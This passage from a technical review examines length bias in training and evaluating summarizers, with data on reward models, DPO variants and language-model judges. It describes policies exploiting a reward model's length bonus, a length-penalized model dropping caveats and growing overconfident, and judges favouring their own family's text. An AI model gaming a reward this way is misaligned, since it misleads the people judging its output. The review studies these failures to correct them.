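| Longest of eight baseline answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, which is a poor result for the reward models. But this doesn't show that extra words alone win comparisons. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight baseline answers gave longer text than the formula did, yet these answers won only about half the time. Training on length must have changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discourages repetition and other padding, so the policy reaches the target length by writing more descriptive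 text.

In the WebGPT column, the reward model's policy wrote 112 more tokens per answer than the formula's policy but gained only two percentage points.

### Attempts to stop the growth

The same project tried seven countermeasures. Four changed the reinforcement learning:

- a drift penalty three times as strong
- rescaling each reward by the recent average and spread of rewards
- a penalty that grows with the length of the answer
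- leaving long answers out of the updates

The other three changed the reward model's training data. One discarded comparisons so that the preferred answer was longer by a given amount, such as 20 tokens, as often as it was shorter by that amount. Another added comparisons in which an answer to the right question was preferred to an answer to a different question. The last kept only about half of the comparisons, selected by an earlier reward model's confidence on each one.

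This table gives win rates against ordinary PPO, so 50% means equally good. Average tokens are again in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Stronger drift penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled reward | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
| Long answers left out | 48% (127) | failed | failed |
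| Balanced comparisons | no result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Mismatched answers added | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Comparisons filtered by confidence | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

"Failed" means that the reward didn't rise during training. No method worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and barely lowered the win rate, which again suggests that many of the extra tokens added little. On RLCD, nearly every method that shortened the answers also made them less preferred.

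Balancing the comparisons gave the best result on Stack, where it produced answers that were shorter than the baseline's but still beat ordinary PPO's. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured longer replies.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking the reward model's confidence in each comparison during training. Its confidence stayed close to zero for most comparisons. Where it was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including when it was wrong. A reward model seems to learn length when it learns little else from the comparisons. Adding mismatched answers, which gave it something else to learn, roughly halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT (from 0.72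 to 0.35) without lowering the model's accuracy.

Larger, 13-billion-parameter reward models were only slightly more accurate. DPO also lengthened the output on all three tasks, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. But when the team trained a reward model on comparisons of which reply was less harmful, the correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO didn't lengthen the replies. Refusals are usually short and harmless. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which quality people were judging, so it is risky to assume the WebGPT results hold for summaries.

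Summarization differs from these tasks in ways that should weaken the bias. A longer answer usually breaks no instruction, but OpenAI asked its labelers to value concision and trained its summarizers on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. RLCD's replies are about as short, but no person chose between them. Still, when OpenAI's labelers compared two summaries that the same model wrote of a Reddit post, they chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time, close to the 55.7% on WebGPT.

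### OpenAI's reward models on summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (1.3B and 6.7B). In one test, labelers improved existing summaries, some by people and some by the supervised baseline. Other labelers then compared each summary with its improved version, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people chose the improved version and how often each reward model gave it the higher score:

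| The improvement made the summary | People | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |

The 6.7B model matched people on improvements that made a summary longer but fell ten percentage points behind them on improvements that made it shorter. If the model had only been less accurate than people, it should have done worse on both. A bonus for length would produce this pattern, since it would help the longer improvements and count against the shorter ones.

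People also accepted longer improvements more often than shorter ones, by 12 points, but this isn't necessarily bias. The overall averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits lengthened the summary, so labelers trying to improve these summaries usually found something missing. The reward model's gap was 23 points, about half of which matches the gap in people's choices. These figures are approximate because the set of edits was small.

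Some artificial tests separate padding from content. In one, reward models scored the title of a post against the same title written twice, which adds length but no information. The 6.7B model scored the doubled title higher 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the 1.3B model. The larger model was worse at rejecting this kind of padding, but better at rejecting a needless "What should I do?" at the end of summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories. It scored the version without the question higher 74.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the smaller model.

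The 6.7B model also scored the first two sentences of a post above the human summary 26% of the time, and the first three sentences 44% of the time. A third sentence adds both content and length, and either could have raised the score. But three random sentences scored above the human summary 40% of the time, which is hard to explain by good choice of content.

In a different kind of test, the team took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often the longer one was also the one that labelers chose, or that the reward model scored higher:

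| Summaries by | Labelers chose the longer | 6.7B reward model scored the longer higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised baseline, TL;DR | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B supervised baseline, TL;DR | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| 6.7B preference-trained policy, TL;DR | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| 6.7B supervised baseline, CNN/DM | 62.4% | 64.7% |

In the first row, the reward model follows length no more than people do. In the other rows, it follows length two to four points more than they do, though the difference is clearly larger than the sampling error only in the second row.

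The 54.3% is not directly comparable with the 66.0% and 89.2% from the test with improved summaries. In that test, one summary in each pair was meant to be better, and the percentages show how often the reward model scored it higher. In a hypothetical set of 100 improvements that shorten a summary and 100 that lengthen one, the reward model would score the longer version higher in 34 of the shortening pairs and 89 of the lengthening pairs, or 62% of the total. People would choose the longer version in 24 and 89, or 56%. These totals are close to the 60% and 57% for the 6.7B baseline's summaries, so most of the apparent conflict between the two tests disappears.

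The remaining difference may reflect how much the summaries varied in quality. A small bonus for length decides a comparison only when the two summaries are otherwise about equally good. Summaries by the 1.3B baseline probably varied more in quality, with some misreading the post, and those errors would outweigh the bonus. Summaries by stronger models are more alike in quality, so length can decide more comparisons.

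The reward model had learned much more than a preference for length. On the 6.7B baseline's TL;DR summaries, it agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other. Always picking the longer summary would have agreed with them 56.9% of the time. This 13-point lead is more than twice that of Singhal and colleagues' reward model on WebGPT. On CNN/DM, the lead shrank to four points (66.5% against 62.4%), perhaps because the reward model was trained only on Reddit posts.

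### How a weak bias grows in training

A reward model that scores the longer summary higher only 54% of the time can still push a policy toward longer summaries. Over the many summaries generated in training, random differences in quality average out, while even a small bonus for length keeps pushing in the same direction. OpenAI's main runs generated a million summaries each.

The mathematics of the training objective shows how strong this push can be. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of the policy writing a long summary instead of a short one would be

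$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{long}} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{short}} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{long}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{short}} \mid x)} \cdot e^{\Delta r / \beta}$$

where Δ*r* is the difference between their rewards and β is the weight of the drift penalty. Suppose two summaries are equally good and equally likely under the baseline, but the longer one gets 0.1 points more. By the formula for the pairwise loss, a reward model with this bonus predicts that people will choose the longer summary 52.5% of the time, which is barely a preference. With β at 0.05, as in OpenAI's main runs, the optimal policy would write the longer summary e² or about 7.4 times as often as the shorter one, or 88% of the time.

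Real training stops short of this optimum, and the same formula also magnifies differences in quality, which is the purpose of the training. But when length and better content both earn reward, length is the easier way to get it, because a policy can add a few words to almost any summary but may lack the skill to choose better content.

The bias can also get stronger as training moves the policy away from the data. Park and colleagues examined the scores that a DPO model implicitly gives to text. These scores had little or no correlation with length on the summaries or replies in the training comparisons, but length explained 30% to 46% of their variation on output from the trained policy. Checking only the original comparisons would therefore have missed most of the problem.

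Summarizers can also grow much longer when trained against a reward model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained policies on TL;DR with and without the drift penalty. Summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 gave the longer summaries a win rate of 42%, against 58% for the shorter ones. When OpenAI optimized too hard against a reward model, the summaries were also long and badly written, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. In OpenAI's main runs, the length limit prevented growth on this scale.

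### Giving length a score of its own

One remedy is to have the reward model learn the effect of length separately from quality. ODIN (2024) gives a reward model two outputs, or heads, that use the same internal representation of the text. During training, the two scores are combined to predict which text people prefer. An extra term in the loss pushes one score to track length and the other to be unrelated to it. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the other, which should reflect quality.

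Discarding a reward model's length score assumes that quality and length are separable. If a summary is better because it includes one more important fact, some of the credit for that fact may end up in the length score, and discarding that score would make the policy leave such facts out. The correction may also be uneven. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that ODIN, which uses this correction, mainly shifted preferences from very long answers to medium ones, and seldom to short ones.

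Shen and colleagues train a main reward model with 7 billion parameters alongside a smaller one, with 560 million, that should learn only length. They give the smaller model a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns, and add random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number intact. The training loss uses the product of the two models' scores, which reduces the pressure on the main model to learn whatever the small model can explain. They then train the policy on the main model's score alone.

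The new reward model worked moderately well on conversations. One policy's replies grew from 513 tokens to 689 with an ordinary reward model but only to 586 with the new one, less than half the growth. People preferred the shorter replies, with a win rate of 57%, so quality appears to have improved.

The small model may have learned to recognize some real quality as well as length. In a test at several sizes, its accuracy at predicting people's choices was always within about a point of the main model's, which would be surprising if it only counted words. These results also don't show how the method would work on summaries, since the TL;DR experiment tested only the drift penalty.

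### Length terms in direct preference optimization

DPO has no reward model to correct, so the correction has to go into the loss. Park and colleagues begin with the usual reinforcement learning objective and subtract α points for every token. The best policy for that objective is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

where |*y*| is the length of the summary. They solve this for the reward *r*:

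$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha |y| + c(x)$$

The last term, *c*(*x*), depends only on the post. It cancels when the pairwise loss takes the difference between two summaries of the same post, which leaves

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

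This is the ordinary DPO loss with one addition, the difference in length. Suppose α is 0.05, a value the team used on TL;DR, and the labeler chose a summary that is ten tokens longer. The length term is 0.5, so at the start of training the formula already gives the labeler's choice a probability of 62%. This leaves the model less to learn from the comparison, and its update is about a quarter smaller than in ordinary DPO. If the chosen summary is ten tokens shorter, the update is about a quarter larger. The model therefore learns most from comparisons where the labeler preferred the shorter summary.

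Park and colleagues tested DPO with an added length term on TL;DR, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 posts with the ones labelers had preferred in the dataset. The length term brought the average length down to slightly above the supervised baseline's. The win rate was a little lower than with ordinary DPO, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

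A second comparison is more informative about quality. Weakening the drift penalty lets a DPO model learn more from the preference comparisons, but it also makes the summaries longer. With the length term, the team could weaken the penalty and still match the average length of an ordinary DPO model with a strong penalty. The win rate was then close to 15% higher, a significant difference. Extra length can't explain much of that gain. The summaries may have had better content or compressed the posts in a way that GPT-4 preferred, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

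Other methods correct the way DPO counts tokens. The logarithm of a summary's probability is a sum with one term per token, so a longer summary contributes more terms and can dominate the loss. SimPO uses the average per token instead:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here γ is the margin by which the chosen text's score should exceed the rejected text's. SimPO also drops the comparison with the baseline model. SamPO keeps that comparison but randomly samples tokens from the longer text so that it counts the same number from both. LD-DPO gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter text and less weight to the rest. Its paper, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reports better performance with output 10% to 40% shorter.

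*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with its own method, OTPO, which gives more weight to tokens that have a close counterpart in the other text and makes the total weight equal for both texts. The results below are for one model answering general instructions, with GPT-4 as both judge and opponent. The last column estimates the win rate if both answers were the same length.

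| Method | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,899 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| DPO | 2,168 | 51.5% | 48.1% |
| SimPO | 1,756 | 40.7% | 47.6% |
| SamPO | 1,806 | 46.3% | 52.2% |
| LD-DPO | 2,036 | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| OTPO | 1,791 | 47.6% | 53.4% |

SimPO trails DPO by almost 11 points on the plain win rate but by less than one point after adjusting for length, so its answers seem to have lost mainly because they were shorter. But when Li and colleagues trained the same model on different comparisons, SimPO's answers were slightly longer than DPO's (1,984 against 1,945).

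Most of OTPO's advantage over DPO comes from equalizing the total weight, which is the simplest part of the method. A version that did this without matching tokens reached 52.6% on the adjusted measure, and matching tokens added less than a percentage point.

Li and colleagues also ran one of the few recent tests on TL;DR. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each method, and GPT-4o compared its summaries of 256 posts with those of the model before preference training. Any summary over 48 words counted as a loss. OTPO's win rate was 8.6 points higher than that of the next-best method, SamPO. The rule stops a summarizer from winning by exceeding the limit, but summaries under 48 words can still differ in length. A method could also raise its win rate just by breaking the limit less often, and the results don't separate that from better summarizing.

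Another reason to be careful with OTPO on summaries is that it treats content found in both texts as the most important and gives less weight to a fact that only one includes. That makes sense for a question with one right answer, but one summary is often better than another because it includes a fact the other leaves out, such as the dwindling savings in the roommate example.

### Does quality hold when length is held down?

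*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) studies chat models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of one model's answers, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When the model was trained with the paper's method, which rescales the rewards, its answers averaged 1,178 tokens and its score on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Length increased during training and then fell back, so the model seems to have found better answers before it learned to shorten them.

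Simpler corrections don't always stay effective over repeated training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) trained chat models over several rounds of DPO. A length penalty and Park and colleagues' length term both reduced length only to a limited extent.

Limiting length can also do damage that a win rate doesn't show. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a chat model with GRPO and a penalty for each token. As they increased the penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's accuracy on factual questions without multiple-choice options fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence it expressed rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without the penalty changed neither measure. The likely reason is that a policy penalized for length drops its caveats first, since hedging takes words and reward models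 tend to score confident text higher.

The researchers use the term "bias substitution" for cases where removing one unwanted route to a high reward pushes the policy towards another. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule it out. Twelve had been shown to improve the trained policy's results, but without a check on whether other unwanted features had increased.

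Lamparth and colleagues also found that a correction for length can look successful only because of how its developers measure it. One method, which *CoLD* (2025) describes among earlier corrections, estimates the average reward for texts of about the same length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied a version of this to five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same instruction, the four newest models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

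The correlation that matters for a summarizer is the one between length and reward across summaries of the same post, because the policy can change its summary but not the post. A correction that only balances long summaries of some posts against short summaries of others could still leave the policy under pressure to write longer summaries, or push it to write shorter ones. A summarizer that learns to save words by deleting "may" or "allegedly" will produce wrong summaries.

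## Do language models used as judges favour longer summaries?

Many language models favour longer summaries when used as judges, but how strongly depends on the model and its instructions. On TL;DR, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Telling it to favour concise summaries brought its win rates closer to people's, but it agreed with them on individual comparisons only about as often as before. More recent judges often rank a shorter summary first when it is more informative. Some judges also favour machine-written text, or whichever summary comes first or last, so they can still be biased when the summaries are the same length.

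### How a model judges a summary

In most studies, the judge model receives a prompt containing the source text and two summaries, labelled A and B, and chooses the better summary. Repeating this pairwise comparison over many texts gives a win rate.

The order of the summaries can affect the judge's choice. Some researchers randomize the order, so that a preference for either position cancels out over many comparisons, though it still adds noise to each one. Others present every pair in both orders, which takes twice as many judgments, and count a win only if the judge picks the same summary both times. Otherwise they record a tie.

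A judge can also score each summary on several qualities. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the judges rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness from 1 to 5, and also ranked all the summaries of a text. Unlike a single choice of the better summary, separate scores can show whether a longer summary won because it was more informative or despite being wordy.

### GPT-4 with and without a request for concision

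Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts for judging TL;DR summaries with an early version of GPT-4. The plain prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points in the post. The concise prompt added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and described a good summary as "both precise and concise". With both prompts, GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison before choosing, and the order of the summaries was random.

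The team wrote the concise prompt because, with the plain prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They then compared GPT-4's choices under both prompts with human choices. In each comparison, a policy trained with PPO that always wrote the most probable next token faced one of three systems: a DPO model, the supervised baseline, or the same PPO policy with much more randomness in its choice of words.

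| | DPO | Supervised baseline | PPO, more random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with plain prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Plain prompt agrees with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Concise prompt agrees with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agree with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

In the first column, DPO narrowly loses to PPO with the plain prompt but beats it with the concise one, as it does with human judges. Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results, in which DPO beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time and PPO beat them 57% of the time.

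The second column matters more for measuring what preference training adds. People preferred the PPO policy to the supervised baseline in 57% of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred it in 73% with the plain prompt and 68% with the concise one. GPT-4's judgments therefore made preference training look considerably more successful than people's did, and the concise prompt removed only about a third of the gap. The human figure is rough because there were only 122 respondents. Length may not explain the whole gap, since GPT-4 could have penalized the baseline's mistakes more than people did.

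If all the percentages in the DPO column cover the same comparisons, the agreement rates imply that GPT-4 with the plain prompt chose PPO where a person chose DPO in about 20.5% of comparisons, and did the opposite in about 9.5%. With the concise prompt, these figures were 18.5% and 14.5%. DPO's win rate moved towards the human one mainly because GPT-4 more often chose DPO where a person chose PPO. In the comparison with the supervised baseline, the same calculation gives 19.5% and 3.5% with the plain prompt, and 16% and 5% with the concise one, so total disagreement fell by only two points.

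So asking for concision reduced GPT-4's bias a little and hid some of the rest. GPT-4 still favoured the PPO policy more than people did in all three comparisons. The hidden bias could reappear with other systems, because the disagreements that balanced out here may not do so in other comparisons.

Later studies on TL;DR have used different prompts:

- *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) copied the concise prompt.
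- Li and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o and added their 48-word limit.
- *β-DPO* (2024) used the plain prompt.
- *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) had GPT-4o consider relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, mentioned penalties for redundancy and excess information, and allowed ties.

Win rates from these studies aren't directly comparable, even when the judge and the opponent are the same. In Rafailov and colleagues' test, changing the judge's prompt moved a win rate by up to seven points.

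### Older scoring models

Before researchers commonly asked chat models for a verdict, they often used a language model's probabilities as a score. The idea is that a good summary should be a likely continuation of the article. The score has the form

$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, S)$$

where *h* is a summary of *m* tokens, *S* is the article or a reference summary, and *w_t* is the weight of each token. The effect of length depends partly on the weights. If every weight is 1, each extra token can only lower the score, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If every weight is 1/*m*, the score is an average, and extra tokens raise it when they are easier to predict than the earlier ones.

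Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 scorers of this kind on summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles and 500 from XSum, a news dataset with one-sentence summaries. When the scorers compared summaries with the article alone, most of those based on BART and GPT models gave longer summaries higher scores. Scorers based on T5, a language model from Google, tended to favour shorter ones, as did scorers fine-tuned on XSum. The pattern was weaker when the scorers used a reference summary.

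XSum-trained scorers preferred shorter text, which suggests that a scorer's length preference comes from its training data. But the test can't fully separate the effect of length from that of authorship. The scorers also favoured summaries by the model they were built on, and BART models without fine-tuning wrote some of the longest summaries, so a BART scorer could give those summaries high scores for either reason. However, GPT-based scorers also rated BART's long summaries highly, which authorship can't explain because those scorers weren't built on BART.

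### More recent judges

The broadest recent comparison, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), covers twelve judges, from small open models to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It collected human choices on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and gave the judges the same pairs in both orders. Ten of the twelve favoured the longer response more often than people did. Using people's choices as the baseline allows for the possibility that the longer response is often better. However, only 25 of the 243 instructions asked for a summary, so the result mostly describes answers to general questions. The two responses also differed by 91 words on average, which is more than the full length of most TL;DR summaries.

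A judge's explanation is little help in detecting the problem. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that fully supported their choices even when people had chosen differently, and that asking for reasons didn't consistently improve agreement with people. The one-sentence comparison that Rafailov and colleagues requested from GPT-4 therefore can't show whether the model chose a summary for its concision.

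Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated padding from completeness. Five judges compared 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that an unbiased judge should have rated as equally good. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

| Judge | Bias towards the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
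| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's score amounts to a difference of six choices, which could be chance. The gap between the judges at the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. In a further 25 pairs, where the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding could recognize a complete answer.

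These were also general answers, and summaries should be judged more strictly on length. It is reasonable to call two versions of an answer equal if they contain the same information, but a summary that takes 2.8 times as many words to give the same facts is worse. A judge with a score of zero would therefore still be too lenient towards padding in summaries.

Some recent evidence from summarization suggests that model judges do not favour longer summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the five models that wrote the summaries also judged them. The human-written references were shorter relative to the source than the models' summaries on all five datasets. The judges still ranked the references above each model's summaries 70% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than people did (66% to 90%).

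These judges weren't just choosing the longer text, but they may still have had some length bias that the references' lead in informativeness and faithfulness could have outweighed. Their conciseness scores are less reassuring, because they rated several models' summaries as concise as the references or slightly more so, although the models had compressed the sources less. Either the extra words were useful, or the judges were rating fluency instead of conciseness.

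### What remains when length is fixed

*Blind to the Human Touch* tested nine small judges, most with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, on summaries of about 100 words. Each judge saw an article with a human summary and a machine one, in both orders, and had to choose the better summary. The judges rarely chose the human summary consistently, and most of them often chose the machine one, even when a model with only a billion parameters had written it. Because the summaries were similar in length, this suggests that length was not the main reason the judges favoured machine text.

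That could be a bias towards machine-written text, or the machine summaries could have been better. The study has no human ratings to settle this, but raters in the RoSE benchmark also gave CNN/DM's references low marks. Judges don't always prefer machine text. When Rafailov and colleagues used their concise prompt on CNN/DM, GPT-4 chose the human reference over the DPO model's summary about two-thirds of the time, though they didn't match the summaries for length.

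The judges in *Blind to the Human Touch* chose machine summaries more often when these shared fewer words and phrases with the human ones. ROUGE gives such summaries lower scores. Part of the pattern was to be expected, because a judge has little reason to prefer either of two nearly identical summaries. To get enough summaries with high overlap, the researchers also had two models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases, so these summaries differed from the others in origin as well as overlap.

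As the overlap increased, the judges more often chose a summary by its position, regardless of who wrote it. Larger models tended to pick the last summary and smaller ones the first. Soumik found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04, but that test used two identical answers and allowed ties. A judge can recognize identical answers and still choose by position when it has to pick between two similar summaries.

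Judges may also rate their own writing differently. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the judge favoured the model from its own family in nine of twelve such pairings. For summaries, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* that some models overrated their own and others underrated them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* avoided the problem by excluding each judge's verdict on its own summaries.

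These preferences can easily look like length bias. If a judge favours the style of a policy that also writes long summaries, its choices will correlate with length even if length itself doesn't affect them. Randomizing the order of the summaries balances out the effect of position on average, but style and authorship can still affect a comparison between summaries of equal length.

### Do judges reward words or information?

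Hu and colleagues argue that length matters to judges mainly because longer answers contain more information. They measure this "information mass" with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much an answer adds beyond what the question makes predictable. With GPT-4 as judge, answers filled with broad, unrelated details lost to ordinary ones, and so did answers pasted three times.

They also collected human judgements. The first two columns below give win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The last two compare each answer with a reference that GPT-4 wrote in the same length band, using five bands, each 200 words wide. The last row is for a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

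| GPT-4's answers | People | GPT-4 as judge | People, similar length | GPT-4, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

GPT-4 gave every kind of answer, including the concise ones, a win rate three to five points higher than people did. There is no sign that it favoured length more than people did. Both preferred more detailed answers, and the advantage of those answers shrank when lengths were similar.

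Hu and colleagues used the same length bands to measure how much DPO had improved three chat models. DPO had made their answers about 80 words longer. It raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual references, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length. About two-thirds to five-sixths of each gain therefore remained when the references were similar in length.

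The method would be of little use on TL;DR, where almost every summary would fall in the band from 0 to 200 words. The 25-word and 45-word summaries of the roommate post would count as equally long. The theory is also harder to apply to summaries, because entropy doesn't measure importance. A sentence about the colour of the roommate's car would add information in this sense, but a good summary would leave it out. Hu and colleagues would treat that irrelevance as a lack of desirability, which they define as independent of length. In a summary, desirability and length are related, because most of the task is choosing what to leave out.

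Language models used as judges don't always prefer longer summaries. The judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* gave the shorter human summaries higher scores for informativeness, and GPT-4 preferred Shen and colleagues' 51-token TL;DR summaries to the 220-token ones.

There is also evidence that judges respond to specific content. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) had GPT-4o insert errors into CNN/DM summaries, for example by swapping a name or changing a tense, and gave both versions to two small judges trained to rate text. They copied parts of a judge's internal activity on the clean summary into its processing of the faulty one, and measured how far the rating moved back toward the clean summary's. In early layers, the rating recovered most when they copied activity at the altered words, and in later layers when they copied it at the end of the prompt, so the judges were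 registering the error itself. One judge tended to give a 2 out of 5 for a swapped name but a 4 for a wrong tense. Most of these edits barely change the length, so length can't explain the ratings. But Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the rating changed, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge misses an error.

GPT-4's preference for repetitive summaries is harder to reconcile with the theory, because repetition adds no information. Perhaps GPT-4 detects an answer pasted three times but not a point repeated in different words. A decisive test would pad summaries without adding facts and have both language models and people compare the two versions. Soumik ran a similar test on general answers, but only with language models as judges.

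Even a judge that rewards only information can choose badly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers about images, where the more informative answer was sometimes wrong. The judges' accuracy was over 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half of them. If judges of summaries behave the same way, a longer summary could win because of an extra detail that the source doesn't support.

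One way to credit information without also crediting words is to have a model list the facts and leave the comparison to a formula. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, do this because they consider direct rankings by language models too unstable. GPT-4o mini splits several summaries of an article into single facts, and a clustering program groups the facts that mean the same thing. Each fact earns as many points as its group has members, so a fact that most summaries include counts for more. The total is then divided by the square root of the summary's length:

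$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{\text{points for all facts in } s}{\sqrt{\text{number of tokens in } s}}$$

A summary twice as long as another needs about 41% more points to match its score. Suppose each fact in the roommate example earns one point and we measure length in words instead of tokens. The 25-word summary has six facts and scores 6/√25, or 1.20. The 45-word summary has eight and scores 8/√45, or 1.19. The scores are nearly equal, which seems reasonable when the choice depends on the reader. Padding the short summary to 45 words without adding a fact would lower its score to 0.89.

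## How did the summarization shared tasks control length and compression?

A shared task is a research competition in which the organizers give every team the same documents and score their systems' summaries in the same way. The organizers can therefore decide how length will count before the systems write anything, instead of correcting for it afterwards. Between 1998 and 2008, the organizers of the main summarization tasks tried measuring the time readers saved, rewarding brevity, and cutting off text over a length limit. These rules mostly stopped systems from winning just by writing more, but they also changed what the systems wrote, and switching rules could change who won.

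| Task | Length | Treatment of other lengths |
|---|---|---|
| SUMMAC, 1998 | A set percentage of the source, or the system's own choice | The reader's time counted |
| DUC 2001 and 2002 | Several targets, from 10 to 400 words | Bonus for shorter summaries (2002) |
| DUC 2003 | 100 words, or 10 for headlines | Bonus for shorter summaries, penalty for longer ones |
| DUC 2004 | 75 or 665 bytes | Excess cut off, no bonus |
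| DUC 2005 | 250 words | Excess cut off, no bonus |
| TAC 2008 | 100 words | Excess cut off, no bonus |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), which began in 2001, and their successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC).

### Measuring what readers can do

In SUMMAC, sixteen systems summarized news articles, both at a set percentage of the article's length and at a length determined by each system. Readers then judged from a summary or the full article whether the article was relevant to a topic, and the organizers measured their speed and accuracy. *SUMMAC* (Mani, Klein and House, 2002) reports that summaries as short as 17% of the article nearly halved the time readers needed, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

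In this kind of test, an extra sentence is worth including if it prevents enough mistakes to justify the time it takes to read, so nobody has to decide in advance how long a summary should be. The test could also show which of the two roommate summaries is better. One group of people would give advice after reading the 25-word version and another after reading the 45-word version, and the organizers could see whether knowing about the dwindling savings improved the advice enough to justify the twenty extra words.

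But the answer holds only for the task tested. Deciding whether an article is about a topic takes less information than advising someone on a lease. A loss of accuracy that isn't statistically significant may also be a real loss that the test was too small to detect. These tests also need a suitable task and many readers. DUC's planners decided to start by scoring the summaries directly and to phase in tests with readers later.

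### Target lengths

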